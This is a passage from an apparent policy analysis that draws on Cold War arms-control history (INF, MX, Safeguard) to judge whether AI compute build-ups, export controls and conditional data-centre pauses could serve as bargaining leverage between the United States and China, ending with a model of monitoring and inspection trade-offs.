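The American programme could still have mattered, because a state that has given up on its own defences has more reason to stop its rival's. *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) quotes a 1973 CIA analysis suggesting that Moscow wanted to limit competition in a field where the United States had significant technical advantages. Soviet leaders may have feared what American engineers could build later more than Safeguard itself, which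 they could see barely surviving in the Senate. Safeguard's one completed site, in North Dakota, operated only from October 1975 to February 1976.

### NATO's missiles and the INF Treaty

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three accurate warheads. It could hit most West European capitals from deep inside Soviet territory, and NATO had nothing comparable in Europe. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history partly written by members of the American delegation, reports that Washington did not find the SS-20 particularly threatening and thought its existing forces were enough to deter an attack. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, disagreed, and the United States agreed to respond largely to reassure its allies.

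On 12 December 1979, NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, each with one warhead. It would also withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads, so the number of American warheads in Europe would fall despite the new longer-range missiles. At the same time, the United States would offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such missiles, with equal limits for both sides.

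NATO's ministers were vague about what would make them stop the deployments. *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979) describes the arms-control effort as a way to remove the need for them. But the ministers still made "a commitment to deployments" and promised only to re-examine NATO's needs in the light of concrete results. They didn't say how low the number of SS-20s would have to be.

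This vagueness probably suited them. Woolf explains that some allies doubted the United States would defend Europe if the Soviets could retaliate against American cities, and that most American nuclear weapons in Europe had a short range. Both problems would have remained even without the SS-20. A firm promise to cancel the new missiles might have appealed to Moscow but worried the allies the missiles were meant to reassure.

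NATO planned to begin deployment in late 1983. Cooper reports that NATO's stated reason for waiting was to give negotiators time, but the weapons weren't ready anyway. In 1979 the Pershing II had a planned range of about 800 kilometres, which engineers had to extend to 1,800. The US Air Force needed a mobile launcher for a cruise missile designed for ships, and the host countries had to prepare bases. NATO therefore gave up very little by waiting, whereas a state that delays data centres it could build today would give up much more.

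Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Ronald Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its SS-20s and older medium-range missiles. Moscow instead proposed that each side cut its medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe to 600, and later to 300. But it counted British and French weapons on the American side, which would have left no room for the new American missiles.

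In 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during what became known as the "walk in the woods". Each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II. The Americans would have had 300 warheads to the Soviets' 225, because each American cruise missile launcher carried four missiles. The Pentagon objected to giving up ballistic missiles while the Soviets kept theirs, and Moscow didn't support the idea either.

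Bohlen and colleagues think Moscow had little interest in a deal because it expected public opposition to stop the deployments without Soviet concessions. That expectation was reasonable. More than a million people protested in Western Europe in October 1983, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Trachtenberg and colleagues. The Soviet Union encouraged the protests, and national elections in Britain and West Germany added to the pressure. Each year of talks gave the protesters more time, while the Soviet Union continued to deploy SS-20s.

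The two sides were still far apart in their last offers that autumn. The United States proposed a worldwide limit of 420 warheads each. The Soviet Union offered to cut 572 of its warheads if NATO cancelled all 572 of its missiles. In November 1983, as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany, the Soviets walked out. They also broke off the separate talks on strategic (long-range) weapons.

For the next 15 months there were no negotiations, and NATO kept deploying missiles. The protest movements lost strength. By the end of 1984 the Soviet Union was quietly signalling that it was ready to return, and in January 1985 the two foreign ministers agreed to hold new talks. These opened in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

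At first the Soviet delegation kept its main demands and tried to make progress on medium-range missiles depend on limits to American missile defences. In October 1985 Gorbachev suggested that a separate agreement might be possible and stopped asking for compensation for British and French weapons. A year later, at the Reykjavik summit, he offered to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe while keeping some in Asia. In July 1987 he agreed to give up the Asian ones too.

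Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The treaty came eight years after NATO's decision and six years after formal talks began, although the delegations negotiated for less than five of those six years. It avoided the problem Hayes had identified with bargaining chips and equality, because zero was an equal limit even though the Soviets had to destroy more than twice as many missiles to reach it.

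The deployments almost certainly contributed to this result. Between 1981 and 1987, the Soviet Union was never willing to sign a treaty that accepted American medium-range missiles in Europe. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that Moscow preferred to give up all of its own medium-range missiles. It may have feared the Pershing II most, possibly because it believed the missile could reach Moscow and kill the Soviet leadership with little warning.

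But Woolf points out that the leaders before Gorbachev responded to the same missiles by leaving the talks, so the missiles alone weren't enough. Gorbachev wanted calmer relations with the West to help him reform the Soviet economy. Cooper replies that Moscow agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took power. That is true, but Moscow had not yet made the concessions that led to the treaty. The best reading seems to be that getting NATO's missiles removed gave the Soviets a reason to make concessions, and that Gorbachev was willing to make them. Bohlen and colleagues also think the outcome might have been entirely different if one of his predecessors had stayed in power.

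The threat to deploy did not produce a deal in the four years NATO allowed for talks. Moscow made its important concessions only after the missiles arrived, and even then it took another two years and a change of leader.

### The MX, a bargaining chip that stayed in place

The MX was an American intercontinental missile. It could carry up to twelve warheads and was accurate enough to threaten Soviet missiles in their silos. President Jimmy Carter had planned to shuttle the missiles between 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah so that Soviet planners wouldn't know where to aim. Local people objected, and his successor, Ronald Reagan, dropped the scheme. Congress rejected Reagan's alternative, and in December 1982 the House of Representatives voted to cut production funding.

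In 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, whose vulnerability to a Soviet attack was the problem the shelters were supposed to solve. Woolf reports that the commission justified this partly by describing the MX as a bargaining chip to win cuts in heavy Soviet missiles. Congress endorsed a smaller version of the plan in exchange for what *Negotiating Primacy* calls mostly cosmetic changes to the American negotiating position.

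Woolf found no evidence that the administration ever planned to cancel the MX missile. The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* had already raised this doubt in December 1982, pointing out that Washington was asking Moscow to cut its land-based missiles by two-thirds while leaving improvements to American bombers and cruise missiles outside the deal. Scoville (1977) had complained that bargaining chips had become the most effective justification for weapons, particularly those of questionable military value. The MX fits this description, since the bargaining-chip argument became more useful in Congress as the military case got weaker.

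The talks the MX was supposed to help led to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991. START halved the number of warheads on the heaviest Soviet missiles. Woolf says the treaty did not restrain the MX, while Cooper says it led the United States to curtail MX production and to cancel a rail-based version and a smaller mobile missile. But Congress had already capped the MX at 50 missiles in silos in 1985, so START can't explain that limit. The treaty may have contributed to the cancellation of the mobile missiles, but the Soviet Union was falling apart at the time, which was reason enough to cancel them.

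The United States eventually agreed to trade the MX. START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated it along with Russia's heavy missiles. By then the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX, and Russia was short of money to maintain its forces. Woolf calls this an unambiguous case of negotiating from strength, but also a warning. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The United States retired its last MX in 2005 anyway, while Russia kept the heavy missiles that the MX was supposed to be traded for.

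New weapons can also slow talks by giving negotiators more to disagree about. START took nine years to negotiate, and Woolf notes that the pace slowed in the final years while the parties looked for limits and counting rules for new American weapons. Cruise missiles, the subject of a monograph by Huisken, likewise became one of the most contentious issues in the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II).

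### Whether the build-ups caused the treaties

Woolf mainly objects to the method used by people who believe in bargaining from strength. They usually start with a successful treaty and look back for spending that came before it. During the Cold War they were bound to find some, because both superpowers were modernising their forces almost all the time, and the same kind of spending also came before failed talks. Testing whether build-ups help would require comparing periods with and without them.

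Cooper blames more than a decade of American restraint for the refusal of China and Russia to hold serious talks. But the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty in 2010 without an American expansion, when relations between them were better. Political relations could explain both the treaty and the later refusals.

The usual lists also leave out attempts that failed. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the Trump administration's arms-control envoy, said that the United States could spend its adversaries "into oblivion" if they did not meet its demands. He never got the three-way agreement he wanted with Russia and China. The Soviet Union also tried to use a build-up as leverage when it warned NATO that it would take "analogous measures" if the Pershings arrived, but NATO deployed them on schedule. Accounts of the INF Treaty usually treat this warning as bluster.

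Much of Cooper's evidence on the INF Treaty comes from interviews with former American officials. Several remember the deployments as decisive, and one called them "absolutely essential". They knew what Washington intended and how Soviet negotiators behaved, but they weren't present when the Soviet leadership made its decisions. They also had reason to believe their own policy had worked. Cooper adds that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power. If so, his rise would be partly a result of the build-up rather than a rival explanation for the treaty. Cooper acknowledges, however, that some recent scholars doubt that the arms race caused the Soviet economic collapse.

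Woolf's evidence also has weaknesses. She notes that American defence spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986 and that START made no progress during the rise. But a new missile takes years to build, and a rival may wait until it arrives before changing its position, as Moscow did with the Pershing II. Either theory would predict a delay between spending and concessions. Cooper also fairly points out that Gorbachev's leadership can't explain the ABM Treaty, which came 13 years before he took power, although Soviet doubts about missile defence might explain it.

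Trachtenberg and colleagues dispute a different claim, often made by critics of American weapons programmes, that each new programme provokes a Soviet or Russian response and that American restraint would lead to restraint on the other side. They quote Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, who said "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, they examine eight turning points in American nuclear policy since the 1960s and find virtually no evidence that restraint was ever reciprocated.

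Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told the Senate that limiting defences under the ABM Treaty would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles. Instead, the Soviet offensive build-up accelerated, possibly because the treaty freed money for it. This is a serious warning for a state that plans to hold back compute in the hope that its rival will do the same without being bound to.

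But the argument also makes threats look less useful. If Soviet programmes followed Soviet goals and depended little on what Americans built, then threatening to build more should not have changed them much either. Trachtenberg and colleagues nevertheless credit the Pershing II with making Moscow negotiate seriously. They accept that the superpowers influenced each other, and are disputing the claim that the United States led the race. Still, they would need to explain further why Moscow responded to American missiles in this case and so rarely in others.

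In *Competitive Arms Control*, Maurer argues that a central American aim in the Nixon-era SALT talks was to steer competition towards areas where the United States had an advantage. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons capped the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, four years before the Soviet Union did. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that the agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizable build-up.

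*Negotiating Primacy* extends this view to START, arguing that the treaty cut the Soviet weapons that worried Washington most while leaving advanced American weapons relatively unconstrained. On this reading, the talks were partly meant to protect the American build-up, so a signed treaty doesn't show that the build-up worked as a bargaining chip.

The record gives Cooper's approach some support, mostly from the INF case. There, NATO had already deployed a weapon its rival feared, which improved the terms it could get from a leader who wanted a deal. None of the four cases shows that a threat to build was enough to bring a reluctant rival to an agreement.

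### What the programmes had in common

| Programme | What negotiators could count | Timetable | What the rival had to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Ships and tonnage | Ships already under construction | A fleet it could not afford to match |
| Safeguard | Bases and interceptors | Yearly votes in Congress | American technology |
| NATO's missiles | Missiles, launchers and warheads | First deployments in late 1983 | A sudden strike on Moscow |
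| MX | Missiles and warheads | Yearly votes in Congress | Accurate warheads aimed at its silos |

Governments owned all of these weapons, so Hughes could offer to scrap battleships and Reagan could promise to destroy missiles without taking them away from commercial users. Governments could also define the weapons in terms of things both sides could count, but they still argued for years about which weapons to include, as in the dispute over British and French missiles.

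All four programmes had some schedule, but only NATO publicly set a starting date years in advance. The date gave negotiators a deadline and made it obvious whether NATO was carrying out its threat. Moscow and the protesters could also plan their opposition around it. Safeguard and the MX depended on yearly votes, so a rival could always hope that Congress would cancel them without getting a concession in return.

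The rival's fear of a weapon affected talks more than the number planned. The Soviets stayed in the Geneva talks when the first cruise missiles reached Britain and left when the Pershing IIs reached West Germany, although NATO planned to deploy more than four times as many cruise missiles. A state that wants to bargain with compute would similarly need to know which uses of it worry its rival most.

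Finally, states could sometimes reuse what they had built for a weapon they gave up. The Washington treaty let the United States finish two of its half-built battlecruisers as aircraft carriers, which proved more useful than battleships in the Second World War. AI chips are much easier to repurpose than a battlecruiser's hull.

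## Which parts of a compute build-up a government could hold back

Companies own most compute, unlike battleships and missiles, and they are buying far more of it than any military. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. If the Pentagon cancelled its whole $29.5 billion AI Arsenal request, the cut would equal less than 5% of that amount. To offer a rival a larger cut, Washington would have to restrain companies at some stage between making the chips and finishing the model.

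| Stage | Who decides in the United States | How fast a hold works | Would a rival notice? | Main cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Commerce Department, Congress, allied governments | Years | Yes, from toolmakers' accounts | Lost sales for allied companies |
| Chips and memory | Manufacturers, mostly in Asia, under export rules | Months | Partly, from manufacturers' revenue | Lost orders |
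| Export licences | Commerce Department, White House, Congress | Days to tighten, months to loosen | Yes, as the buyer | Lost chip sales |
| Permits and power | Local and state authorities, utilities | Months to stop, sometimes years to restart | Yes, from satellite images | Low until the chips arrive |
| Military purchases | President and Congress, through yearly budgets | Months | Mostly, except for secret programmes | Less military capacity |
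| Large training runs | Companies | Hours or days | Hardly | Slower research |

### From the chip factory to the training run

Controls on equipment take the longest to have an effect. A chipmaker needs years to turn new lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, into a large output of chips, so these controls are poorly suited to talks with milestones a few months apart. The United States also needs its allies' cooperation, because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make some of the most important tools. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. To slow its own side's growth by withholding equipment, the United States would have to restrict sales to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

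AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that the US extended its controls to this memory and to more foreign-made goods in December 2024. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out customer checks for companies that make and package chips. Withholding memory could greatly limit China's production of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

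Local authorities grant the land permits for data centres, and utilities and state regulators arrange most of the power. The federal government has direct control mainly on its own land, such as the Army bases it has offered to developers. A county could block a site that the president wanted to use as a threat, or approve one during a pause.

The cost of a pause depends heavily on whether the owner has already bought the chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1-gigawatt site costs $40 billion, including $25 billion for chips, and that financing costs 8% a year. If the owner finishes the buildings and power supply but waits to buy chips, a year's delay costs $1.2 billion in interest. If it buys the chips and leaves them switched off, interest rises to $3.2 billion. The chips also lose one of the 3.9 years in which they can train frontier models, a loss worth another $6.4 billion, which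 brings the total to $9.6 billion, eight times as much. But a site without chips takes longer to bring into use, which would slow a government's response to cheating, and a slow response makes cooperation harder to sustain, as in Gan's model.

Military purchases are the easiest for a government to stop, since Congress can refuse to fund them. But the armed forces could rent commercial capacity instead, so cancelling a military supercomputer doesn't limit how much compute the military can use.

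American companies don't generally need permission for a large training run, so holding back this stage would probably require a new law. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a version of this in 2026 for research that AI systems carry out themselves. If such research passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to shift chips and staff towards serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. This is probably the cheapest hold for chip owners, because they would keep earning money from their chips. It is also the hardest for a rival to see. IFP proposed it to manage risk, not as a bargaining tool, though it also recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage.

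### What private ownership does to the threat and the promise

A build-up gives a state leverage only if the state would build without a deal and stop with one. Companies are already paying for American data centres, so Beijing has little reason to doubt that they will be built. But it has good reason to doubt that Washington would stop them, because an AI deal would have to be worth more than everything the United States gains from building, including profits and economic growth that have nothing to do with China.

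Washington would also have to overcome the companies' resistance. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, against a bill that would have let American customers buy AI chips before China could. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the campaign got the bill removed from the annual defence package. A law that stopped American customers from installing chips would threaten far more revenue.

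A law letting the president cap new installations might add more leverage than another data centre would, because it would show that the government can stop the build-up. Washington could also use contracts. The Army, for example, could charge developers less to build on its bases in return for a clause that delays chip installation by up to a year if talks reach a milestone. The Army would need to agree the clause before construction, since companies will demand more compensation once they have spent the money.

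China's government has more direct control. *China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that Beijing has endorsed building moderately ahead of demand and encourages local governments to subsidise construction. Large technology firms and state-owned enterprises are leading the development of AI computing centres in more than 30 cities. The magazine City Journal reports that the state-owned Bank of China has pledged 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, to finance such centres. The state provides these loans and subsidies and can withdraw them, although cities and companies that have started building will object in China too.

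Beijing also controls chip imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let the first of Nvidia's H200 chips through to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. Each company's US-licensed allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

A government with more control over its build-up can also offer empty concessions more easily. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year, according to City Journal, and its main shortage is of advanced chips. If it paused data-centre construction, it might give up only buildings that it had no chips to fill. An American pause in buying chips could be just as empty if the buyers were still waiting for power. Each side should therefore ask the other to hold back whatever is scarce in that country.

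A Chinese pause would be easier to order than an American one but harder to check. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could hide large clusters of chips at aluminium smelters and other sites that already use a lot of power. It also suggests that the United States might not discover major Chinese advances until one or two years later.

### Export controls, the lever already in use

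The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, and the Commerce Department issued a rule for these sales the next month. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China of half the amount American customers receive.

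Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US government approved nearly 880,000, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Far fewer reached Chinese data centres. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping without publicly explaining why.

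On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives China-based companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the ratio used earlier, that many chips draw less than a megawatt. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

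The department planned for the rule to take effect three days after its release and to give data centres already serving Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. Loosening controls is slower. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Nvidia said the H200 licensing process took more than half a year, even though the official in charge pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

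Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres inside the United States. Renting is better than selling for bargaining, because Washington can end a rental if talks fail but can't take back a chip that has reached China.

### How large the compute gap is

The value to Beijing of relief from export controls depends on how far behind China is in computing power. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. But these totals count weak and strong chips equally, and nearly 2.7 million of China's were modified versions made for the Chinese market.

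The gap is much larger when measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies China had about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates from Epoch AI data that the main American cloud providers have about 16 million of the 20 million sold worldwide since 2022, or about eight times China's total.

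All of these figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk expects the estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* to be right only to within a factor of ten, mainly because smuggling and foreign rentals are hard to trace. The May post estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end would be more than four times the compute China has at home.

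The gap in chip production may be growing. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, David Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He attributed much of this lead to export controls. But CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match its American rivals. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, at about 100,000 chips.

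This makes the H200 licences more important than they might seem. H200s do about as much arithmetic as H100s, so if all of the nearly 880,000 approved chips were H200s, they would have raised China's total by more than 40%.

### Whether to trade the controls away

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) argues that well-targeted controls delay China's frontier AI and give the United States time to deploy its own. It points out that China was already spending heavily on its chip industry in 2014, so lifting the controls would not end that effort. On this view, the United States could not recover the time it would lose by relaxing the controls in a deal.

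CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* objects on legal grounds to using export controls as bargaining chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits controls to national security and specific foreign-policy aims, and earlier governments never bargained with them. If Washington drops a control in return for soybean purchases, that suggests the control was never needed for security. Dropping one in return for verified limits on Chinese AI would be easier to defend, because the limits would reduce the danger the control was meant to address.

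Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are worth less than Washington believes. Smugglers get around them, better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and much of AI's value comes from spreading it through the economy, which doesn't always require the largest models. Washington has also changed its policy so often that allies can't plan around it. Chatham House would add other controls, including compute thresholds, limits on how people use models and checks on cloud customers.

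These are good reasons to expect the controls to lose value, but they still have some. Chatham House accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources. In NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council says hardly anything upsets Beijing more than the controls, except perhaps Taiwan. Yet Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s suggests that it won't offer much in return for older chips. After the November rule, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for domestic chips. Every new restriction gives China another reason to replace the products Washington is withholding.

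Easing export controls is also an odd reward for restraint, because China could limit its own chip production, receive Nvidia chips in return and end up with more compute than before. Washington could prevent this by licensing chips only for declared, monitored sites and counting them towards an overall limit on China's compute.

Congress may soon make such a trade harder. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the defence package. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The others would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. A ban written into law is a more credible threat than a licensing policy, but a president without the power to lift it couldn't offer to do so in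 negotiations.

### China's counter-leverage in minerals

China also has export controls it could use in bargaining. In December 2024, in retaliation for American chip restrictions, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. According to the Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), pressure from Chinese export controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

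China suspended its ban on critical mineral exports in November 2025. According to NDTV Profit, the two countries then reached a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals. After the November 2026 chip rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. A week later, it still extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move goes further. China's general licensing system and its ban on exports to American military users remain in force, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends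 suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

Chip controls can achieve only so much in AI talks. Washington already limits its chip controls in exchange for minerals, and it can't easily offer the same restraint again in return for limits on data centres. If it tightened the controls because AI talks had stalled, China could respond by cutting off materials that the American build-up needs.

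### Writing the condition

A workable condition would state what the government will hold back, what the rival must do and by when, and what happens if the rival doesn't do it. Suppose the United States plans three tranches of 1 gigawatt, each with about a million H100-equivalents and a date by which China must meet a milestone. The United States prepares the land, buildings and power for all three, but installs a tranche's chips only if China misses the milestone for that tranche.

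| Release date | Milestone that holds the tranche back | Total released if China meets no milestones | If it meets only the first | If it meets all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The two sides exchange declarations of their AI chips | 1 GW | 0 | 0 |
| 1 January 2028 | Each side completes a trial inspection in the other country | 2 GW | 2 GW | 0 |
| 1 January 2029 | They agree on written monitoring rules | 3 GW | 3 GW | 0 |

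The middle case jumps from 0 to 2 gigawatts because a missed milestone also releases any earlier tranche. Without that rule, China could hand over a declaration, refuse all inspections and still permanently block a gigawatt. At the illustrative costs above, keeping all three sites ready but empty would cost $3.6 billion a year. If companies owned the sites, the government would probably have to pay that cost.

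Three gigawatts would hold more compute than all of China had at the end of 2025, but it is small next to American growth. If the American cloud providers expand their 16 million H100-equivalents 2.6-fold in a year, they add another 3 million in about nine weeks. China would gain very little if three sites were held back while companies built dozens of others.

The condition should therefore apply to the national total. Washington could set a ceiling on all American AI chips and raise it by a million H100-equivalents each time China misses a milestone deadline. That would require the legal power over companies discussed above. The offer should also lapse if China's total grows beyond a stated amount, because otherwise China could meet each milestone on the last possible day and keep building in between.

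### How progress can be faked or disputed

A government could submit a declaration on time and still misstate what it has. If China declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, American analysts could not show that the figure was false, since Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China might also leave out smuggled chips to protect the companies that bought them, so the parties may need to agree not to use declarations to punish anyone. They would also have to decide who declares a chip that is located in Malaysia, owned by an American company and used by a Chinese one. At this stage, it makes sense to require a complete list of sites in an agreed format and leave inspectors to check its accuracy later.

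In a trial inspection, the host can steer visitors to a site chosen to impress them, so the visiting side learns more if it picks the site from the declared list at short notice. Governments can also sign monitoring rules that leave out the difficult parts, so the condition should list what the rules must contain, such as the quantity to measure and how often inspectors may visit.

The state making the offer can cheat too, for instance by passing off a power shortage as restraint. To make its offer believable, it could show the rival its power contracts and chip orders before the first date in the offer.

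The November 2026 rule shows how unwritten terms lead to disputes. Washington presented the rule as closing loopholes, while Beijing said it broke the consensus between the two presidents, who were about to meet. Neither could point to a text to support its position. The timing may also have had little to do with China's conduct. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributing the rule to the controversy surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

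Consulting the rival on the wording could prevent some disputes, but it is politically risky. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments on the draft conditions for H200 sales and passed them to the US government. The disclosure added to complaints that the administration was too accommodating to China. Open consultation between the two governments would be easier to defend than comments sent through a chip supplier.

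### The speed of talks and the speed of growth

Arms talks have usually taken years, and at current growth rates AI compute multiplies in that time. The table compares the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports with a much slower rate of 1.5-fold.

| Negotiation | Approximate length | Growth at 2.6-fold a year | Growth at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington conference | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
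| ABM Treaty | 2.5 years | 11-fold | 2.8-fold |
| INF Treaty | 6 years | 309-fold | 11-fold |
| START | 9 years | 5,400-fold | 38-fold |

The largest figures are not forecasts, because power and money would run out long before compute grew that much. But even at the slower rate, if talks lasted as long as the INF negotiations, a ceiling proposed at the start would be less than a tenth of the compute in use when they ended. Governments would have to scrap most of their chips to comply, or restart the talks with a new ceiling.

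The worked schedule is faster than most of these talks, but unchecked American capacity could still grow by about 60% in the six months between its first two dates. A temporary ceiling during the talks would help, as long as it expired automatically if they stalled. The parties could also negotiate over a ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922, because a ratio stays meaningful while the totals grow. China would be unlikely to accept anything close to today's ratio of eight to one, and the United States would be just as unlikely to offer equality.

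## Why inspection exposes more in computing than in missiles

Under the schedule imagined above, each country would complete a trial inspection in the other by January 2028. An inspector who visits a data centre to check a declaration also sees how the owner has connected the chips, how heavily it uses them and perhaps who the customers are. A rival could use much of that in an arms race or a war. Information that proves compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses, a problem political scientists call the transparency-security trade-off. Every inspected agreement faces it, but it is especially severe in computing because one building can serve a chatbot, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency at once.

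### How much monitoring a deal needs, and how much it can bear

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals rarely reach arms agreements, when both should prefer one that preserves their relative position at a lower cost than an arms race. They find the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect wherever it liked.

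The model has two states, A and B. B can arm, and A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either starts a costly conflict, which can be a war or an arms race, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in arms. If the investment succeeds, B becomes stronger and A has to offer it more from then on. If it fails, A may still find out about the attempt, and is more likely to if B has admitted monitors.

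Without a deal, B keeps the monitors out and arms, and A may attack or build up in response. Under a deal, A offers B more than B could get from conflict, and B refrains from arming as long as

d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − k

Here d is the discount factor, as in the repeated game above, p is the chance that one period of arming succeeds, and q is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. S is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, G is what B gains by arming successfully rather than being punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

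Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the two states are dividing something worth 10. Conflict would leave A with 5 and B with 3 and destroy the other 2, but a newly armed B could get 8. Trying to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 per period and succeeds 20% of the time, and d is 0.9. B then complies if A has at least a 31% chance of detecting an attempt. If A's spies and satellites give it that chance, the two can sign what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. If they give it only a 10% chance, a deal requires B to let inspectors in.

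Opening B to inspection may help A in a conflict, since inspectors can recruit spies, pick out targets and notice weaknesses. A may then do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and B can expel the inspectors and arm openly. In the example, if A's value from conflict rises from 5 to more than about 6.1, no division of the 10 satisfies both sides.

| What A gains in a conflict, at B's expense, from each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
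|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 37% | 66% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 51% | 38% | No |

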